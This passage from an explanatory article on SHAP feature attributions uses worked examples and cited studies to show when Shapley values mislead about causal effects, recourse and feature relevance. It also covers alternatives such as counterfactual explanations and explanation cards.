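In effect, the method explains f × p, the model multiplied by the data density, instead of the model. The ManifoldShap paper gives an example in which this credits the wrong feature. Let X1 and X2 be independent standard normal variables, and let the model be f = exp(x_1²/2). The density p is proportional to exp(−x_1²/2) × exp(−x_2²/2), so multiplying it by f cancels x_1. X2 therefore gets all the credit and X1 gets none, although X1 is the only feature the model uses.

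Speed is another obstacle to these methods. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the audit that involved fraud analysts, left out manifold-based methods because they often require generative models or assumptions unsuited to systems that must respond within milliseconds. Users of marginal SHAP can still check for extrapolation by saving the model's outputs for the mixed records and plotting them beside its outputs for real ones, as Borgonovo and colleagues did. In the housing example, the plot would show a price of −1,000 before anyone interpreted the 448.

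## What averaging over coalitions does to the causal reading

Even if every mixed record were realistic, a marginal SHAP value would still be hard to interpret as an effect. Each v(S) is the average result of an intervention on the model's inputs, so the difference between two of them is the effect of one further intervention. A SHAP value is a weighted average of these differences, and that average may not be the effect of anything a user could do.

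In the running example, the model is 10·X1 + 20·X1·X2 and the instance is (1, 1). The table compares the SHAP values with the results of three experiments on each input.

| | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the average output after writing the instance's value into every reference record | 7 | 2 |
| Average fall in the instance's output after redrawing this input alone | 15 | 10 |
| Fall in the instance's output after switching this input to 0 | 30 | 20 |
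| Marginal SHAP value | 11 | 6 |

With two features, the SHAP value is halfway between the results of the top two experiments. With 20 features, those two experiments each have a weight of 1/20, because a feature is equally likely to join at any of the 20 positions. The other 90% of the weight goes to changes in records that mix the applicant's values with another person's.

There is an experiment whose average result is 11. Put the features in random order, draw a reference record, and overwrite the features ahead of X1 with the instance's values. Then overwrite X1 and note the change in output. In half of the trials the change is zero, because the record already has X1 = 1. In 20% of trials it is 10, and in 30% it is 30:

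11 = 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 30

Switching X1 from 0 to 1 adds 30 for this instance, where X2 is 1, but would add only 10 if X2 were 0.

A different model can give X1 the same value even though X1's effect on the instance has the opposite sign. Suppose switching X1 to 1 adds 70 when X2 is 0 and subtracts 10 when X2 is 1. X1 again gets 0.2 × 70 − 0.3 × 10 = 11, but changing X1 to 0 in the instance's record would now raise the output by 10. Extrapolation does not cause this mismatch, because all four input combinations occur in the data.

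### Descriptions that claim too much

In their July 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey describe marginal SHAP as measuring how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value, but their own example contradicts this. For the model f = x_1·x_2, the instance (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), marginal SHAP gives each feature 1/2, but forcing either one to 0 lowers the output by 1. Their description fits occlusion, a method they cover separately, which replaces part of an input and records the change. It also fits marginal SHAP with a single baseline if the model has no interactions. With interactions, the occlusion effects generally don't add up to the difference in output between the instance and the baseline. In this example they add up to 2, while the difference is 1.

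In *SHAPEX*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) make the more careful claim that the Shapley value is a "model-level" conditional average treatment effect. Their method, ShapeX, explains classifiers of time series such as electrocardiograms. It learns short patterns that help to distinguish the classes, finds the segments of a series that match them, and computes a Shapley value for each segment. ShapeX removes a segment by replacing it with a straight line between its ends, so it has no reference distribution and is not a form of marginal SHAP, but the causal claim would apply equally to marginal SHAP.

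In causal inference, a conditional average treatment effect is the average effect of a treatment among cases that share some characteristic, such as the effect of a drug on patients over 70. In ShapeX, the treatment is keeping a segment instead of masking it, the outcome is the model's output, and the condition is which other segments are present. Each contribution is an effect of this kind, but the Shapley value averages over the conditions. In the running example, X1 has an effect of 7 when X2 comes from the reference record and 15 when X2 comes from the instance. Its Shapley value is the average, 11, which is not its effect under either condition.

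If we drop "conditional", we can accurately call 11 the average treatment effect in the random-order experiment, but it lacks the usual practical meaning of an average effect. The average effect in a drug trial helps predict what will happen if doctors treat similar patients. The Shapley value averages over coalitions, which are steps in a calculation, and nobody expects to encounter them in the proportions the average uses.

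On 112 datasets, Huang, Jin and colleagues masked the time steps that each explanation method ranked lowest and measured how well the classifier still worked. On average, the classifier performed best with ShapeX's ranking. This is good evidence that ShapeX finds the segments a classifier relies on, but it doesn't test the causal claim, because a ranking can be useful even if its scores don't measure the size of any effect.

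### Why this output and not that one?

A more modest reading treats SHAP values as explaining a difference between outputs. The obvious choice is the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which is 30 − 13 = 17 in the running example. Kumar and colleagues object that there may be no case whose output equals the average, so nobody would have expected it. There is no such case here, since the model only returns 0, 10 or 30.

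They also discuss an alternative from Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly's *The Explanation Game* (2019), which is to ask why the model returned f(x) instead of f(r), where r is a particular reference case. If r is (0, 0), the question is why the output is 30 instead of 0. The answer is the single-baseline Shapley values, 20 and 10. Each is the effect of overwriting one input, averaged over the two orders in which the inputs can be overwritten.

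On its best causal reading, SHAP divides the difference between two real outputs among the interventions that lead from one to the other. An attribution of 20 to X1 does not imply that changing X1 alone would change the output by 20.

Kumar and colleagues doubt that people want an average over every possible contrast. They cite a review by Tim Miller, who found that people explain an event by selecting a few contrasts that matter to them. In one of his examples, from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings only if it lives at certain temperatures and has at least one of two mutations. People prefer to explain the wings by the temperature, because long wings require it but don't require either particular mutation.

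If we compare a long-winged beetle that has only the first mutation with a beetle that has neither mutation and lived in the cold, Shapley's rule gives half the credit to the temperature and half to the mutation. That seems fair for this beetle, since changing either would have prevented the long wings. The preference for temperature comes from considering other long-winged beetles too. If we instead compare the beetle with one that lived at the same temperature and has neither mutation, the mutation gets all the credit. Choosing the reference case therefore answers part of the objection. The rest applies when marginal SHAP uses a whole population as the reference, because the user sees only the average of many such comparisons.

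### Positive values and equal shares

Applicants who see that a feature raised their score may conclude that more of it would raise the score further. Kumar and colleagues show why this can be wrong with a model that has one input:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

The model returns 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of (x − 1)² is 2, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a SHAP value of 2. This is the highest output the model can return, so any change to x would lower it. But since their x is above average, the person might think that a higher x would raise the output further.

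The SHAP value does not indicate which way a person should move x. Two other people, at x = 0 and x = 2, both have an output of 1 and a SHAP value of 1, but one should raise x and the other should lower it. This example has no interactions or coalitions to average over, so the problem comes entirely from comparing a person with a distant average instead of with slightly different versions of the same person.

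Comparing the person with someone who got the desired outcome doesn't fully solve the problem either. Kumar and colleagues point out that replacing one of the person's inputs with the successful applicant's value is only one of the interventions that SHAP averages.

Their other example multiplies several independent features that all have mean zero. As with the two-feature product earlier, the average output stays at zero until every feature is set, so all features get equal shares, whatever their values. For the inputs 1, 2 and 5, the output is 10 and each share is 3.33. But raising the first input by 0.1 would add 1 to the output, while raising the third by 0.1 would add only 0.2.

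Whether SHAP is informative here depends on the question, though Kumar and colleagues conclude that it is not. Equal shares are reasonable for someone asking which input the result depends on, because redrawing any one of the inputs lowers the output by 10 on average, but they are useless for someone asking which small change would help most. Equal shares also require the feature means to be zero. With two independent features that both have mean 1, the inputs 2 and 5 would get shares of 3 and 6.

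### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such failures are possible for any instance if the model can be moderately complex. The idea is easiest to see with a single feature, whose SHAP value is

φ = f(x) − average of f over the reference distribution

If we change the model only far from x, its behaviour near x stays the same, but the average changes, and so does the SHAP value.

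Suppose that x is 0.1, the reference distribution is uniform between −1 and 1, and the user wants to know how the model behaves between −0.1 and 0.3. In this interval, one model returns its input, so its output rises, while another returns 0.2 minus its input, so its output falls. Both return 0.1 at the instance and average 0.1 over the interval, which contains a fifth of the reference distribution. Both get a SHAP value of 1 if they return −1.15 everywhere else, because their overall average is then −0.9, and a SHAP value of 0 if they return 0.1 everywhere else. The user therefore cannot tell from the SHAP value whether the output rises or falls near 0.1.

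The theorem covers all attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.
- Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Conditional SHAP generally lacks linearity when features are correlated, because it can assign a nonzero attribution to a feature the model does not use. The theorem in this form therefore does not cover conditional SHAP.

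Consider a user who must decide between two descriptions of how the output depends on one feature near x, such as "rising" and "falling". The user sees only the attributions and may apply any rule to them, including one that involves chance. Let a be the rule's lowest probability of a correct answer among all the models that rise, and b its lowest probability among all the models that fall. According to the theorem,

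a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin instead of using the attributions gives a + b = 1, so no rule based on the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof relies on the intermediate result that, for any behaviour near x and any number, some model has both that behaviour and that number as the feature's attribution. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have identical attributions. If the rule answers "falling" with probability p for these attributions, it is right with probability 1 − p for the rising model and p for the falling one. These probabilities add up to 1, so the rule's worst-case probabilities of being right for rising and falling models add up to at most 1.

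The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary beyond the interval the user asks about, and the reference distribution must put some probability there. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. A yes/no feature has no values outside the interval, so this argument does not apply to it directly. But interactions can cause the same ambiguity, as in the model where X1 got a SHAP value of 11 although switching it off would raise the output.

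The theorem shows how little a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy its two requirements, as marginal SHAP does. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim.

### How often the sign misleads

A worst-case guarantee does not establish how often SHAP misleads in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider a simple class of models, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at x = 1, the SHAP value and the model's slope differ in sign for between 25% and 50% of models if the average of Xⁿ over the reference distribution is between 1/2 and 1.

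For example, let n be 2, and let the reference distribution have mean 0 and an average X² of 0.6. The SHAP value is then 0.4a − 1, which is positive when a is above 2.5. The slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The signs therefore disagree when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which is about 30% of models.

The result also depends on the reference mean, which the stated condition leaves out. If the reference is a single case at 0.8, the average of X² is 0.64, which meets the condition, but the signs disagree for only about 2% of models. The bound holds when the reference mean is zero, as it is for standardised features.

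Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments in 2022 on five tabular datasets, covering wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone, and three sets of images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and explained the outputs for 20 test cases per network. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to find out how the model really behaved, then checked whether the attributions could predict the answers to two questions:

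- For recourse, the question was whether raising the feature would give a higher average output than lowering it. The test answered yes if the attribution was above a cut-off.
- For spurious features, the question was whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. The test answered yes if the size of the attribution was above a cut-off.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases, whatever the cut-off. On some of the tabular tasks, methods that use only the model's behaviour near the instance did much better, including the gradient (the slope of the output at that point). On images, every method performed close to guessing.

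The recourse results are less damaging to SHAP than they look. In a linear model where a higher income raises the score, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative SHAP value for income. Under the recourse test, this would imply that lowering the income would help. That inference would be wrong about half of the time even for a linear model, although a user could recover the exact coefficient by dividing the SHAP value by the income's difference from the mean. Similarly, the test for spurious features would miss an important feature whose value is close to the mean.

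The experiments thus show that a common way of reading SHAP values fails, but the values may still contain information about these networks. The theorem is stronger in this respect because it covers any rule for interpreting the values, including one that corrects for the mean. But it does not apply to linear models, and it concerns only questions about changes near the instance. It does not affect the reading of SHAP as an account of the difference from a reference case. In later theoretical work that supports the general point, Günther and others (2025) found that attributions of this kind are informative only about sufficiently simple models.

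Researchers draw conclusions that depend on such guarantees. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, which interpreted Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a criterion had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment. A zero can also result from effects that cancel. With the running example's reference data, X1 would get zero for the instance (1, 1) if switching it on added 15 when X2 is 0 and subtracted 10 when X2 is 1.

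### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have used logic to argue that Shapley values can rank features wrongly. They look for minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. They found models in which an irrelevant feature gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, or a relevant feature gets a Shapley value of zero.

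The running example's data can produce such a case. Suppose the model returns 30 whenever X1 is 1. When X1 is 0, it returns 60 if X2 is 0 and 10 if X2 is 1. For the instance (1, 1), X1 alone guarantees the output of 30, so X1 is relevant and X2 is not. The average prediction is 40, so SHAP has a difference of −10 to divide between the two features.

| | Joins first | Joins second | Marginal SHAP value |
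|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| X2 | −20 | 0 | −10 |

Marginal SHAP attributes the whole difference to X2 and none to X1, even though, in this record, changing X2 would not affect the output and switching X1 to 0 would lower it by 20.

The SHAP calculation correctly accounts for the difference between this person's output and the average. The average is high because many reference records have both features at 0 and an output of 60, and setting X2 to 1 in those records lowers their output to 10. The model also uses X2 whenever X1 is 0, so the dummy property does not require X2's SHAP value to be zero. However, this does not help a user who took the ranking as a list of the inputs that this person's output depended on.

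One could also keep Shapley's rule and change the value function, setting v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. X1 would then get all the credit. The ranking would match Huang and Marques-Silva's notion of relevance, but the values would no longer divide up the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

### What a plot of SHAP values can hide

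Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others, who found that many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis shows but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that whoever provides an explanation should also say which conclusions it supports.

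They describe a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, the marginal SHAP value of age is −0.22. In a plot of SHAP values against age, most patients aged about 43 have values between −0.3 and −0.1, and older patients have higher values. The doctor might conclude that similar patients have similar SHAP values, that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, and that predicted risk rises with age in general.

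None of these conclusions has to be true. Günther, Szabados and colleagues show that, for one patient, the SHAP values of age among the 50 most similar patients are both positive and negative, even at nearly the same age. For another, the values rise steadily with age among similar patients, but the patient's own prediction falls when only age increases. The plot doesn't show this fall because changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of the other features. For example, if chest pain during exercise raises the predicted risk less in older patients, part of the effect of age will appear in the value for chest pain.

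The running example shows the same thing on a smaller scale. For the record (0, 1), the output is 0 and the SHAP values are −14 for X1 and 1 for X2. Changing X1 to 1 raises the output by 30, but the SHAP value for X1 rises by only 25, from −14 to 11. The other 5 points are added to the SHAP value for X2, which rises from 1 to 6 although X2 has not changed.

A plot of SHAP values shows the effect of changing a feature if and only if the model is additive, meaning it has no interactions. Few complex models are additive everywhere, but some are nearly additive among similar patients. Günther and colleagues prove a bound that can be used to check this for a group of similar patients. For each of the d features, the variance of its SHAP value among patients in the group with the same value of that feature must be at most ε on average. An additive model can then reproduce the predictions for the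 group with a mean squared error of at most d²ε.

The explanation card for SHAP plots each feature's SHAP values for the 50 patients most similar to the one in question. It also draws two lines that enclose all the changes in the prediction when the feature is varied in each patient's record and the other inputs are left unchanged. If the lines are close together and follow the SHAP values, the doctor can read the plot as showing the effect of a feature such as age on the prediction for similar patients. If they are far apart, the card warns against this reading.

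This safeguard is sensible and would catch the patient whose prediction falls with age. But the lines come from changing age and running the model, without SHAP, so a doctor who only wants to know how the prediction responds to age could look at them and skip the SHAP values.

### Asking the model directly

People can answer most of the questions they bring to SHAP more directly by changing one entry, such as Mr. X's marital status, and running the model again to see whether the decision changes.

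An applicant who doesn't know what to change can use a counterfactual explanation, a similar record with a better outcome. Günther and colleagues give the example of a 32-year-old who learns that she would get the loan if her account balance rose from $4,000 to $14,000. This is a precise answer about one record, but she will probably also expect that $15,000 would be enough and that the advice will still hold when she has saved the money and is two years older. With a complex model, both expectations can be wrong. Günther and colleagues' card for a counterfactual explanation therefore lists the changes under which the advice stays valid. In an example based on German credit data, the advice to save 100 marks also holds for larger savings, but only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account.

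A user can vary one input in the applicant's record and plot the output to see how it responds over a whole range. For Kumar and colleagues' model 2 − (x − 1)², the curve shows that the output peaks at x = 1. Plotting fifty values takes fifty model runs. A partial dependence plot averages such curves over many records, so it can hide opposite responses in different people. Plotting the individual curves avoids this.

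Reporting interactions separately, instead of dividing them among the features, helps show how features work together. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley–Taylor index, which assigns credit to groups of features as well as to single ones. For pairs in the running example, it reports the 8 points from the interaction between X1 and X2 separately, so a reader can see that almost half of the difference requires both features. For the product of three centred features with the inputs 1, 2 and 5, a version that includes groups of three would assign all 10 points to the three features together. The explanation is longer, since 20 features form 190 pairs, and the numbers still describe a comparison with the reference population.

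Repeated queries can also come with a guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know whether small changes to some inputs affect the output, for example whether a model that reads X-rays responds to a watermark. The user changes these inputs at random many times and checks whether the output changes. If the user knows a limit on how steeply the output can change, a noticeable effect cannot be confined to a tiny range of inputs, so enough random changes will probably reveal it.

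For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 model runs would detect a change of more than 1% in the output with over 90% probability and no false alarms. This assumes that pixels change by up to 5% and that the output never changes faster than the input. Under the same assumptions, a single input would need fewer than a dozen runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so the method is better for testing a specific suspicion than for searching through all the model's inputs.
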